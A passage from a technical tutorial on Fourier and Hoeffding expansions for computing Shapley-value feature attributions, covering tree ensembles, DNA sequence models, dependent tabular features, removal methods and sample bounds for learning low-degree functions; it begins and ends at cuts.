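For every set S in either subtree, the average of the two coefficients goes to S, and half their difference goes to S with i added. A leaf is a constant, so the recursion starts there and works upward. In the example, $f_0 = 2x_3 = 1 - \chi_3$ and $f_1 = 1 + 4x_2 = 3 - 2\chi_2$, and the split on feature 1 combines them like this:

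| Set S | F(S) in f₀ | F(S) in f₁ | F(S) in f | F(S with 1 added) in f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| {2} | 0 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| {3} | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A split at most doubles the combined number of terms in its two subtrees. A leaf has one term, so a tree of depth d has at most $4^d$ terms. Both subtrees have a constant term, and counting it once lowers the bound to $(4^d+2)/3$. For d = 2 this bound is 6, which is the number of terms in the example. In the AND basis, a split is $f = f_0 + x_i(f_1 - f_0)$, and a similar count gives at most $3^d$ terms.

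Random forests average trees, and boosted ensembles add them up. Since the expansion is linear, T trees of depth d have at most $T \cdot 4^d$ non-zero parity coefficients, regardless of the number of features. Twenty trees of depth 3 on 236 features have at most 1,280 non-zero coefficients out of about $10^{71}$. At depth 8 the bound rises to 1.3 million, which is less manageable. Butler and colleagues apply the same recursion to boosted trees that they fit as surrogates for language models.

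### Shapley values without a sum over subsets

For the full input (1,1,1), the formulas of the previous section give Shapley values of 1 + 4/2 − 2/2 = 2 for feature 1, 4/2 = 2 for feature 2 and 2 − 2/2 = 1 for feature 3. These values add up to 5, the change in the function's output from the empty mask to the full one.

Here removing a feature sets it to 0. Practitioners more often replace it with its value in a background example and average the model's output over a background dataset, without conditioning on the features they keep. Shapley values computed this way are called interventional SHAP values. With one background example, the value function is again a tree of depth at most d, even if the original features are continuous, because the outcome of a test on feature i depends only on whether i is kept. If the outcome is the same either way, the test can be removed. With a whole dataset,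 the value function is an average of such trees, so its degree is still at most d.

Rebuilding the expansion for every input and background example would be wasteful. Gorji and colleagues expand the model once, as a function of its binary inputs, and then use a closed formula for each parity term. Let z be the input to explain, b a background example, and $S_b$ the set of features in S on which z and b differ. Switching those features from b's values to z's, one at a time, flips the sign of $\chi_S$ at each step. By the averaging argument used earlier for masks, each feature in $S_b$ gets $-2\chi_S(b)/|S_b|$ if $|S_b|$ is odd and zero if it is even. Summing over the expansion and averaging over the background set B gives

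$$\phi_i = -\frac{2}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\ \sum_{\substack{S:\ i \in S_b \\ |S_b|\ \text{odd}}} \frac{F(S)\,\chi_S(b)}{|S_b|} .$$

With k non-zero coefficients, computing all n values takes a number of operations proportional to n · |B| · k.

Suppose the background example is (0,0,1) instead of (0,0,0). Feature 3 has the same value in both inputs, so its attribution is 0. For feature 1, the term $-\chi_1$ contributes 2 and the term $-\frac12\chi_{13}$ contributes −1, while the term for features 1 and 2 contributes 0 because both features differ. The attributions for features 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 2 and 0, which sum to the change in output from 2 to 5.

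### Speed against TreeSHAP and sampling

Gorji and colleagues compared their method with TreeSHAP, the standard attribution algorithm for trees, on random forests of 20 trees with maximum depths from 3 to 8. They fitted the forests to four datasets. Three concern protein variants and have 13, 80 and 236 binary features. The fourth has 40 features and records how long a graphics processor takes to multiply matrices under different settings. Their method was an order of magnitude faster than TreeSHAP at every depth on the 13-feature and 40-feature data. It was also much faster on the other two datasets, but the speedup shrank as the trees grew deeper.

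One would expect this from the operation counts. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) gives the running time of default TreeSHAP as $O(TLD^2)$ for T trees with at most L leaves and depth D. A full tree has $2^D$ leaves, whereas the number of parity terms can grow like $4^D$. Much of the speed probably comes from the independence of the terms in the sum, which lets a graphics processor compute many at once.

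The timed results were not quite exact, either, because Gorji and colleagues first pruned the expansion, keeping at least 99.95% of its energy (the sum of the squared coefficients). They checked that the resulting Shapley values matched TreeSHAP's with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99. Since Shapley values are linear, the error equals the Shapley value of the discarded part. *SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* (2025) bounds this error in terms of the discarded part's root-mean-square size, which here is at most $\sqrt{0.0005}$, or 2.2%, of the whole function's.

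The paper's most striking result, a speedup of 10 to 10,000 times over LinRegShap, comes from a different experiment, in which the method could only query the model and had to estimate the expansion first. LinRegShap estimates Shapley values by regression on sampled masks. The accuracy one needs also matters. On the 80-feature protein data, KernelSHAP, a common sampling method, reached an $R^2$ of 0.999 with its default number of samples and 0.90 with a fiftieth of that number. Both scores were measured against a run with ten times the default number.

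### Credit for a feature that does not matter

When features 1 and 2 are both present, the example tree returns 5 without testing feature 3. The exact Shapley value of feature 3 is still 1, a fifth of the total.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) build a general objection on cases like this in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise. In the example, the only such set is {1, 2}, so feature 3 is irrelevant.

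They fill in removed features by averaging over all their values with equal weight, so using 0 as the baseline does not cause the problem. One of their examples is a classifier with the same shape as our tree, which outputs $x_2$ if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ otherwise. At the input (1,0,1) it outputs 0, and features 1 and 2 alone determine that output. With their averaging, the Shapley values are −1/4, −3/8 and +1/8, so feature 3 again gets a non-zero value despite being irrelevant. For our tree, the same averaging gives 1.25, 1.5 and 0.25.

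Shapley values can also rank an irrelevant feature above relevant ones. If we change the leaf value 2 in our tree to 6 and go back to setting removed features to 0, the output at (1,1,1) is still 5, and features 1 and 2 still determine it. But the Shapley values become 0, 2 and 3, so feature 3, which is irrelevant, ranks first, and feature 1, which is relevant, gets 0. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones for Boolean functions with any number of variables.

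One reply is that Shapley values measure something different. They divide up the change in output from the empty input to the full one, and feature 3 does affect the output as features are restored. In the original tree, restoring it before feature 1 raises the output by 2. This happens in half of all orders, so its Shapley value is 1. I think this reply is correct, but it doesn't help people who read the ranking as a list of what the prediction depends on, as many do.

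One could also change the value function and keep the Shapley formula. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the problem to sets of features that should not count toward a feature's importance.

We can make this precise with a value function that is 1 if the kept features are sufficient and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so its Shapley value is zero, while every relevant feature gets a positive value. In our tree, the values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The problem therefore comes from averaging the model's outputs, not from averaging over feature orders.

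Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a broader negative result. It covers every attribution rule that is linear and complete (another word for efficient). For sufficiently rich classes of models, including neural networks, such a rule can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves when a feature changes. A small version of the problem is easy to construct. The three functions below all output 0 for the empty mask and 5 for the full one:

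| Function | Shapley values | Output without feature 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $2x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$ | 2, 2, 1 | 4 |
| $x_1 + 4x_1x_2 + 2x_3 - 2x_1x_3$ | 2, 2, 1 | 5 |
| $2x_1 + 4x_1x_2 + 3x_3 - 4x_1x_3$ | 2, 2, 1 | 6 |

Removing feature 3 lowers the output of one function, leaves another's unchanged and raises the third's, yet all three functions have the same Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and testing the model on it directly. Their theorem concerns a single number per feature, so it does not apply to the full expansion, which correctly gives the effect of removing feature 3 for all three functions.

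### What exact values cost for other models

The efficiency property also shows why exact Shapley values are hard to compute in general. If removed features are filled in uniformly at random, the values add up to the output minus the function's mean. For a logical formula, the mean is the share of assignments that make it true. Computing the Shapley values would therefore let us count those assignments, which is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. For a tree, the mean is easy to compute from the leaves.

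The removal rule matters as much as the model. The original definition of SHAP fills in removed features conditionally on the kept ones. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, survey what is known for that definition and add results of their own:

| Model | Distribution of the features | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, deterministic decomposable circuits | Independent | Polynomial time |
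| Decision trees | Naive Bayes, or the empirical distribution of a dataset | #P-hard |
| Decision trees, disjoint DNFs, weighted automata | Markovian | Polynomial time |

Deterministic decomposable circuits are a class of logical circuits that includes decision trees. A disjoint DNF is an OR of ANDs in which at most one AND can be true at a time. A weighted automaton is a finite-state machine that computes a number from a sequence. In a Markovian distribution, each feature depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it.

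The #P-hard row is consistent with the fast algorithm above, which also uses a tree and a dataset, because the row concerns a different average. Gorji and colleagues average over the same background examples for every mask, so the value function stays an average of small trees. The conditional rule averages only over the examples that match the kept features, and that set changes with the mask. Marzouk and de la Higuera report that TreeSHAP's developers claimed to compute the conditional version exactly, and that later work found flaws in the claim.

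Huang and Marques-Silva argue that no variant of the Shapley value whose value function respects relevance can be computed in polynomial time for deterministic decomposable circuits, unless P = NP. Their alternative measure requires listing every irreducible sufficient set, which they concede is difficult for complex models.

For models outside these classes, we can compute exact values for a surrogate. Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, use a tensor network as the surrogate, which stores a large table of coefficients as a product of small ones. The computation needed for Shapley values and pair interactions then grows polynomially with the number of features and the size of the small tables. The accuracy of these values for the original model depends on how well the tensor network fits it.

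### Smallest sufficient explanations

If relevance is the goal, one could report the smallest sufficient set of features instead of scores. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) defines a set as sufficient if the prediction stays the same for every input that is within a given distance of the original and agrees with it on that set. The paper studies this problem for neural additive models, which are sums of neural networks that each take a single feature. It extends these models by letting each network take a small group of features, and calls the size of the largest group the order.

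At order 1 the problem is manageable because each feature can lower the score's margin by some worst-case amount, independently of the others. One therefore frees the features with the smallest amounts first, until the margin runs out. The number of verification queries needed to find these amounts is proportional to the number of features. In each query, a solver tries to prove a bound on a network's output.

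Refaeli and colleagues prove that for some constant order the problem is already $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, as it is for neural networks in general. This class sits one level above NP and contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every response?" Here the choice is a small set of features, and the responses are the values of all the others. Unless the hierarchy of such classes collapses, a polynomial number of calls to a solver for NP-complete problems is not enough. (The paper concludes that exponentially many calls are necessary, but hardness of this kind does not establish that much.)

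Shapley values are linear in the function, so one can compute them from the expansion term by term. Checking that a set of features is sufficient is still hard in general, even when the expansion is known. It requires finding the worst case over all the free features at once, and minimizing even a degree-2 polynomial in binary variables is NP-hard. A single tree is an exception, because one can check every leaf that remains reachable.

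The problem becomes tractable again when the interactions are sparse and the groups of features overlap only to a bounded extent, and Refaeli and colleagues can then find the smallest sufficient set for the original model. For denser interactions they use a stricter condition, strong sufficiency, which considers the worst-case values of the free features separately for each network, so the same feature can take different values in different networks. Every strongly sufficient set is sufficient, and the number of rounds of verification queries is again at most linear. Across nine benchmarks, their methods gave much smaller explanations than the standard approach of deleting features one by one.

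Whether a set of features is strongly sufficient depends on how the function is split into components. In the example tree, suppose the prediction is positive when the output is at least 4, and features 1 and 2 are fixed at 1. If the four AND terms are separate components, $x_3$ can be 0 in $2x_3$ and 1 in $-2x_1x_3$. The total is then 1 + 4 + 0 − 2 = 3, so the set is not strongly sufficient. If the components are instead the two branches, $x_1(1+4x_2)$ and $2(1-x_1)x_3$, the second is zero because $x_1 = 1$, so the total is always 5 and the set is strongly sufficient.

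## DNA models and tabular data: features with many values or with dependence

Every position in a DNA sequence holds one of four letters, and none of them means "absent". Tabular data raises a different problem, because its columns may take many values and usually carry information about one another. We can still explain a prediction by keeping some features and removing the rest, but we now need to distinguish the model from the value function. The model h maps an input x to an output, where $x_i$ is now the value of feature i rather than a switch. The value function f is still defined on masks and depends on both h and the removal method.

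### Fourier expansions over an alphabet

Number the letters of an alphabet from 0 to q − 1, and let $\omega = e^{2\pi\sqrt{-1}/q}$, a complex number whose q-th power is 1. Every function of n positions has exactly one expansion

$$h(x) = \sum_k F(k)\,\omega^{k\cdot x}, \qquad F(k) = \frac{1}{q^n}\sum_x h(x)\,\omega^{-k\cdot x},$$

where k assigns a number from 0 to q − 1 to each position and $k \cdot x = k_1x_1 + \dots + k_nx_n$. With two letters, ω is −1 and this is the parity expansion. The terms are orthogonal for much the same reason as before. If k and k′ differ at some position, then running through all q letters there multiplies the product of one term and the other's complex conjugate by equally spaced points on a circle, which sum to zero.

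A term involves the positions where k is non-zero, so each set of s positions has $(q-1)^s$ terms, compared with one in the parity expansion. A pair of DNA positions ($q = 4$) has 9 terms, and a pair of protein positions ($q = 20$, for the 20 amino acids) has 361.

For example, suppose a model of two DNA positions outputs 16 for the sequence AA and 0 for any other sequence. If A is numbered 0, the model's Fourier expansion has 16 terms, each with coefficient 1. The three non-constant terms that involve only a given position add up to 3 if its letter is A and to −1 otherwise.

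Suppose we remove a position by averaging over all four letters with equal weight. The average wipes out every term that involves a removed position and leaves the others alone, so f(S) is the sum of the terms that involve only positions in S. That is the AND expansion again: the terms that involve exactly the positions in T, evaluated at x and added up, give the AND coefficient a(T) of the value function. Splitting each one equally among its members gives the Shapley values,

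$$\phi_i = \sum_{k:\,k_i \neq 0} \frac{F(k)\,\omega^{k\cdot x}}{|k|},$$

where |k| is the number of non-zero entries in k. The interaction indices follow from the same a(T) by the formulas given earlier. For three sequences, the model above gives:

| Sequence | Constant | Position 1 | Position 2 | Pair | Output | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 16 | 7.5, 7.5 |
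| AC | 1 | 3 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 1.5, −2.5 |
| CC | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

A single list of coefficients covers all sixteen sequences, whereas the sentence classifier in the earlier sections needed a new expansion for each sentence.

The numbering of the letters is arbitrary, but it affects sparsity. For example, A and G are purines. The function that is 1 for a purine and 0 otherwise has two terms when A, C, G, T are numbered 0 to 3, but three when the order is A, G, C, T. A pattern that requires purines at ten positions then has 1,024 terms under the first numbering and 59,049 under the second. The coefficients a(T), and so the exact attributions, are the same either way, but an algorithm that can recover only a few thousand terms would find the pattern only under the first numbering.

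### Paying once for a whole model

A model of 20 DNA letters has about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, so nobody can compute all its coefficients directly. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Computing Sparse Fourier Transforms of q-ary Functions*, developed q-SFT, an algorithm for functions with few non-zero coefficients. It finds s non-zero coefficients with a number of queries proportional to s · n, and its error vanishes as the number of possible inputs, $q^n$, grows. The guarantee allows s to be $q^n$ raised to any fixed power less than 1. For 20 letters, s would be 1,024 at the fourth root of $q^n$ and about a million at the square root.

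One could instead encode the letters in binary and use an older algorithm for parities. Erginbas and colleagues call this inefficient and fundamentally incompatible with the existing sparse transforms. One problem is that many bit strings may not encode a sequence. Twenty amino acids need five bits, so 12 of the 32 codes are unused, and fewer than 1% of the bit strings for ten positions encode a protein. With one-hot encoding, which uses one bit for each possible letter at each position, only about one in a million bit strings encodes a ten-letter DNA sequence. An algorithm that picks its own queries would mostly query strings for which the model has no output.

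In *SHAP zero Explains Genomic Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost*, Tsui, Musharaf and colleagues (2024) turned q-SFT into an explanation method. SHAP zero first computes a sparse transform of the model, which they call a sketch. It then uses the sketch to compute the Shapley values and interactions of each new sequence without querying the model again.

Researchers applied SHAP zero to TIGER, which predicts how well guide RNAs work, inDelphi, which predicts DNA repair outcomes, and Tranception, which predicts protein fitness. According to the formula in the appendix, sketching took about 4 million queries for TIGER and 6 million for inDelphi, though the main text gives the larger number for TIGER. The version published at NeurIPS, *SHAP zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost* (2025), reports a speedup of orders of magnitude over existing methods.

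The first step is worthwhile only if one wants to explain many sequences. Suppose a sampling method uses 2,000 masks per sequence and fills the removed positions from 100 background sequences. Each explanation then takes 200,000 queries, so a sketch of 4 million queries takes as many as 20 explanations. The sketch would save a biologist with thousands of sequences many queries, but someone with only three would need fewer queries with sampling.

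The method is weaker on accuracy. The sketches reproduce TIGER with an $R^2$ of 0.55, inDelphi with 0.82 and Tranception with 0.97. The Shapley formula is exact for the sketch, but the TIGER sketch doesn't capture 45% of the model's variance, so the attributions miss any credit that belongs to that part.

The size of the resulting error is also hard to judge by comparing SHAP zero with KernelSHAP, because the two methods remove features differently. SHAP zero treats all letters as equally likely, while KernelSHAP takes replacement letters from background sequences, so the two could disagree even with unlimited queries. Averaging over all letters creates another problem for proteins, because a chain with random amino acids at most positions looks little like an evolved protein or the model's training data.

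Columns in a table can have different numbers of possible values. Nine yes/no columns and one with four categories give 2,048 possible rows, but if every column had to have four values, there would be 1,048,576. The GFast algorithm, from *Efficient Algorithm for Sparse Fourier Transform of Generalized q-ary Functions* (2025), allows a different number of values for each column. On synthetic functions, it ran 8 times faster than existing Fourier algorithms and used a sixteenth of the samples. On models of heart disease and protein fitness, it used up to 13 times fewer samples. When the outputs are noisy, the number of samples it needs grows with s · n² instead of s · n.

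### Independent features with their own distributions

In most tables the values are not equally likely either. *SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* builds an expansion for independent features, each of which may have any distribution over finitely many values.

The construction handles one feature at a time. Start with the constant function 1 and add functions of that feature that have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another, until there are as many functions as the feature has values. For a yes/no feature that equals 1 with probability p, the only addition is $(x-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, up to sign. Then multiply together one function from each feature, in every possible combination. Independence makes the mean of such a product equal to the product of the means, so the combinations are orthonormal, and there are as many of them as there are possible inputs.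 They therefore form a basis $\Psi_k$, where $k_i = 0$ means that the constant was chosen for feature i. The coefficient c(k) is the mean of $h\,\Psi_k$, and

$$\phi_i = \sum_{k:\,k_i\neq 0} \frac{c(k)\,\Psi_k(x)}{|k|}.$$

This is the DNA formula with a different basis, and the proof is the same. The removal method now draws each removed feature's value from that feature's own distribution.

Suppose a fraud detector outputs 1 for a payment that is both foreign and made at night, and 0 otherwise. 20% of payments are foreign and 50% are made at night, independently. For a payment with both properties, the constant is 0.1, the term for "foreign" is 0.4, the term for "night" is 0.1 and the pair term is 0.4. The Shapley values are 0.6 for "foreign" and 0.3 for "night". "Foreign" gets more because it is rarer, so keeping it changes the average output more. If we set removed features to 0 instead,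 each would get 0.5.

A feature with three or more values allows many choices of basis functions. The choice changes the individual coefficients but not the sum of the terms for a given set of features, so it does not affect the attributions.

### Continuous inputs

A continuous feature needs infinitely many such functions, but the sum for each set of features still makes sense. Take h = tu, with t and u independent and uniform between 0 and 1:

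$$tu = \tfrac14 + \tfrac12\left(t-\tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12\left(u-\tfrac12\right) + \left(t-\tfrac12\right)\left(u-\tfrac12\right).$$

At t = u = 1, each feature gets 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. At t = 1/2 and u = 1, feature t gets 0 because both terms containing t are zero at its mean of 1/2, although the output still changes with t. An appendix to *SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* works with real-valued features directly and uses the ordinary Fourier transform to bound the effect of high frequencies on the attributions.

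More often, people reduce a continuous feature to kept or removed. The expansion in masks is then exact and finite, but it compares the current value only with its replacement. If h = t(2 − t), the input is t = 2 and the baseline is t = 0, the output is 0 at both points, so the attribution to t is 0 even though the output rises to 1 at t = 1. Averaging over many replacement values avoids this particular problem, but it still gives one number, whereas the expansion in t gives a curve. For a patient with a blood pressure of 150, an attribution can show how much the reading raised a risk score compared with a baseline of 120, but not how a reading of 145 would affect the score.

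Dividing the range into bins keeps a rough version of the curve but removes all differences within a bin. Each bin also adds another function to the basis.

### Why dependence breaks orthogonality

Statisticians know the sum over sets of features as the Hoeffding decomposition, or functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), after Wassily Hoeffding's work of 1948. It writes the model as

$$h(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} h_S(x_S),$$

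where $h_S$ depends only on the features in S. For independent features,

$$h_S(x_S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,\mathbb{E}[h \mid x_T],$$

with the average taken over the features outside T. This is the alternating sum for an AND coefficient. If the features are fair coin flips, $h_S$ is simply $F(S)\chi_S$, as *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* points out. The terms are mutually orthogonal, and their variances add up to the variance of h.

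Now let two yes/no features agree most of the time:

| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Each feature still takes its two values with equal probability, but the correlation between the two features is 0.8. The mean of $\chi_1\chi_2$ is also 0.8 instead of zero, so the two parities are no longer orthogonal. Choosing other mean-zero functions of each feature would not restore orthogonality, because every such function of a yes/no feature is a multiple of its parity. The variance of $x_1 + x_2$ is 0.9. The features' own variances contribute 0.5, and their covariance contributes the other 0.4, which belongs to neither feature alone.

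Charles Stone in 1994 and Giles Hooker in 2007 therefore treated mutual orthogonality as a consequence of independence and imposed a weaker condition, called hierarchical orthogonality, which requires $h_S$ to be orthogonal to every function of a proper subset of S. For two features, the pair term can't contain any part that is a function of one feature alone, but the two single-feature terms need not be orthogonal to each other.

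For yes/no features, this is enough to make the decomposition unique as long as every combination of values has positive probability. The Hoeffding paper proves it and gives the basis explicitly:

$$\psi_S(x) = \frac{\chi_S(x)}{2^{|S|}\,p_S(x_S)},$$

where $p_S(x_S)$ is the probability of the values that the features in S have. To check the condition, take a proper subset T of S and average $\psi_S$ times a function of T. The division by $p_S$ cancels the probabilities, and for each setting of the features in T the signs of the remaining features sum to zero. Uniqueness follows by counting dimensions. The functions of the features in S form a space of dimension $2^{|S|}$, the terms for smaller sets use up all but one of these dimensions, and $\psi_S$ spans the last. With fair, independent coins, $p_S = 1/2^{|S|}$ and the basis reduces to the parities. The counting argument fails for features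 with more than two values, where each set has more than one dimension to fill.

In the example, $\psi_{12}$ is 0.56 when the features agree and −5 when they differ. The AND of the two features becomes

$$x_1x_2 = 0.45 - 0.25\,\chi_1 - 0.25\,\chi_2 + 0.09\,\psi_{12} .$$

At (1,1), the pair term contributes 0.05, compared with 0.25 under independence. When two features nearly always agree, their AND is close to their average, so the single-feature terms capture most of what looked like an interaction. At (0,1), which occurs in one row out of 20, the pair term is −0.45. As disagreement becomes rarer, $\psi_{12}$ becomes more extreme where the features disagree, so estimates of its coefficient depend heavily on a few unusual rows.

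### Six datasets and missing combinations

The requirement that every combination occur is strong. A column with four categories is usually encoded as four yes/no features, exactly one of which is 1, so 12 of the 16 combinations are impossible. Even without such columns, 80 yes/no features have about $10^{24}$ combinations, too many for any dataset to cover.

When some combinations of feature values are missing from the data, different sums can describe the same function. If two features always agree, then $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ are equal on every row. The Hoeffding paper chooses one decomposition by penalizing the absolute and squared sizes of the coefficients during fitting. The squared penalty tends to share credit equally between duplicates, while the absolute penalty alone may arbitrarily credit only one. The paper calls the procedure a heuristic and leaves open whether any choice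 is the right one.

Its experiments fit expansions of order 1 or 2 to models trained on six datasets, including the four from the tree experiments described earlier:

| Dataset | Features | Order | Terms | R², tree model | R², neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entacmaea protein | 13 | 2 | 92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Chess endgames | 35 | 1 | 36 | 0.90 | – |
| Graphics processor | 40 | 2 | 821 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
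| GB1 protein | 80 | 2 | 3,241 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Mushrooms | 116 | 1 | 117 | 1.00 | – |
| Green fluorescent protein | 233 | 1 | 234 | 0.97 | 0.72 |

Here $R^2$ measures the fit to the model on the rows of the dataset, not on random masks. The fits took between 0.02 seconds and about two minutes on a laptop. Pairs are clearly not enough for GB1. The 0.97 for the fluorescent protein makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the tree model scored only 0.59 on the protein data and had probably learned little beyond separate effects.

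The uniqueness theorem covers only the first row, the Entacmaea data. These data contain each of the $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ combinations exactly once, so the features are independent and the basis is orthogonal. As expected, the new method and the SHAP methods give nearly the same results there.

On the other datasets, the paper splits each term equally among its features and finds feature rankings close to TreeSHAP's. For neural networks, it compares the method with KernelSHAP on a single input from each of these datasets. The agreement is encouraging, but the method cannot match both exactly, since KernelSHAP and the default TreeSHAP compute different quantities. KernelSHAP fills in removed features from background rows, while TreeSHAP weights the branches of a tree by how many training rows went down each one, which approximates conditional averaging. The answers can differ considerably. For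 the two-feature AND at (0,1), splitting the Hoeffding terms equally gives −0.475 and 0.025, while Shapley values with conditional averaging are −0.675 and 0.225.

### One sum, three removal methods

The choice of removal method matters even for a model as simple as $h = x_1 + x_2$. Keep the joint distribution above, in which the features agree 90% of the time. The table lists the Shapley values of the two features for two inputs:

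| Removed features are | At (1,1) | At (1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| set to the baseline 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| set to the baseline 1 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| drawn independently of the kept ones | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| drawn conditionally on the kept ones | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, −0.9 |

The calculation for the last entry starts from the mean output, which is 1. Keeping $x_1 = 1$ raises it to 1.9, because $x_2$ is then also 1 with probability 0.9. Keeping only $x_2 = 0$ lowers it to 0.1, and keeping both gives 1. Feature 1 therefore adds 0.9 whether it comes first or second. At (1,1), the same method gives the value function an AND coefficient of 1 − 1.9 − 1.9 + 2 = −0.8 for the pair, although the model only adds the two features. Bordt and von Luxburg warned that conditional removal can create such interactions.

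All four rows are exact, but each for a different value function, which depends on the model, the input and the removal method.

A fixed baseline suits a comparison with a particular alternative. A doctor might ask why this patient's score is higher than that of a patient with normal readings, and a bank might compare a rejected applicant with a typical accepted one. Using a fixed baseline takes one model run per mask and no assumptions about the data. But a feature that equals its baseline gets an attribution of zero no matter how much the model uses it, as the row for baseline 1 shows. Many inputs also have no natural baseline. In an image, for example, zero is a black pixel, which may be what the model uses to make its prediction.

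Independent drawing avoids having to pick one alternative. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that these Shapley values are averages of single-baseline attributions. At (1,1), feature 1's attribution is 1 for every background row with $x_1 = 0$ and 0 for the others, which averages to 0.5. A feature that the model doesn't use always gets zero. This is the method to use for questions about how the model itself works, such as whether a lender's model uses a forbidden column.

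When several features are missing, there are two ways to draw them independently of the kept ones. They can be drawn together from one background row, as in KernelSHAP, or each from its own distribution, as the product basis assumes. Both give the same attributions when the model is a sum of single-feature terms. For $x_1x_2$ at (1,1), each feature gets 0.275 if the background values come from the same row and 0.375 if they are drawn separately.

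The usual criticism of independent drawing is that it tests the model on inputs that rarely occur. To evaluate the mask that keeps only $x_1 = 1$, it sets $x_2$ to 0 half the time, although $x_2 = 0$ in only a tenth of the data with $x_1 = 1$. The model's outputs may be arbitrary on combinations absent from its training data, and the attributions then depend on those outputs.

Conditional drawing measures how much the expected prediction changes as someone learns the features' values, and it depends only on how the model behaves on inputs that occur. When the features always agree, the three earlier models, $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$, make the same predictions on all real inputs, so at (1,1) conditional drawing gives 0.5 to each feature in all three. Independent drawing gives (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), which correctly reflects how each formula uses the features.

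The drawback of conditional drawing is that it can credit a feature the model doesn't use. For $h = x_1$ at (1,1), with the original 90% agreement, it gives 0.3 to feature 1 and 0.2 to feature 2, because knowing $x_2$ helps to guess $x_1$. An auditor therefore can't take the 0.2 as proof that the model uses feature 2. The Hoeffding decomposition is a compromise, since it accounts for the dependence when separating interactions from single effects but has no terms involving an ignored feature when all combinations can occur.

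Conditional drawing also requires estimating the joint distribution, and the computation can be infeasible even when that distribution is known. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) shows that when features are independent, computing exact SHAP values is tractable for linear regression but #P-hard for logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid activations. Under simple distributions with dependent features, the computation is intractable even for linear regression.

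## Random masks: learning a low-degree function

Suppose a model has 1,000 features and all we have is a record of its outputs at uniformly random masks, each of which kept each feature independently with probability 1/2. We assume the outputs lie between −1 and 1, as probabilities do, and that the value function f has degree at most d. The goal is to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a surrogate h whose mean squared distance from f over all masks is at most ε.

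The number of coefficients, D, is large even for small d. With 1,000 features, there are 500,501 sets of at most two features and 166,667,501 sets of at most three.

### Estimating every coefficient

Since F(S) is the average of f times the parity of S over all masks, the same average over N sampled masks $X_1, \dots, X_N$ estimates it:

$$\alpha_S = \frac{\chi_S(X_1)f(X_1) + \dots + \chi_S(X_N)f(X_N)}{N}.$$

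The same sample of masks works for every set S. The algorithm of Linial, Mansour and Nisan computes $\alpha_S$ for all D sets of at most d features and returns $h = \sum_S \alpha_S \chi_S$.

Zhang goes through the analysis. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of bounded random numbers strays from its mean, a given $\alpha_S$ is off by more than b with probability at most $2e^{-Nb^2/2}$. The chance that any of the D estimates is off by more than b is at most D times that, which equals δ when $N = (2/b^2)\ln(2D/\delta)$. By Parseval's identity, the mean squared error of h is the sum of the squared errors of its coefficients, so it is at most $Db^2$. Setting this equal to ε gives

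$$N = \frac{2D}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{2D}{\delta},$$

and since D grows like $n^d$, the number of samples grows like $n^d \log n$.

For n = 1,000, d = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is 184 million masks. Without noise, 500,501 chosen masks are enough to find a degree-2 function exactly, which is one reason many practical methods choose their masks. The random-mask method needs so many because small errors in half a million estimated coefficients add up. This happens even if f has only twenty non-zero coefficients, and nearly all of the errors then come from terms whose true coefficients are zero.

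### Keeping only the large ones

According to Zhang, people long believed that $n^d \log n$ was the best possible rate. In 2021 Iyer, Rao, Reis, Rothvoss and Yehudayoff reduced it to $n^{d-1}\log n$. Soon afterwards, Eskenazis and Ivanisvili reduced it to $\log n$ in *Learning Low-Degree Functions from a Logarithmic Number of Random Queries* (2021). Their algorithm computes the same estimates as before but keeps those with $|\alpha_S| \ge a$ and sets the rest to zero.

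The hard part is showing that the discarded terms don't matter. By Parseval's identity, the squares of the coefficients add up to at most 1, so at most $1/a^2$ coefficients can exceed a in size. But f could still consist entirely of small coefficients. For example, a million coefficients of size 0.001 have squares that add up to 1, and a threshold of 0.01 would discard all of them.

The Bohnenblust–Hille inequality excludes this for bounded functions of low degree. It states that

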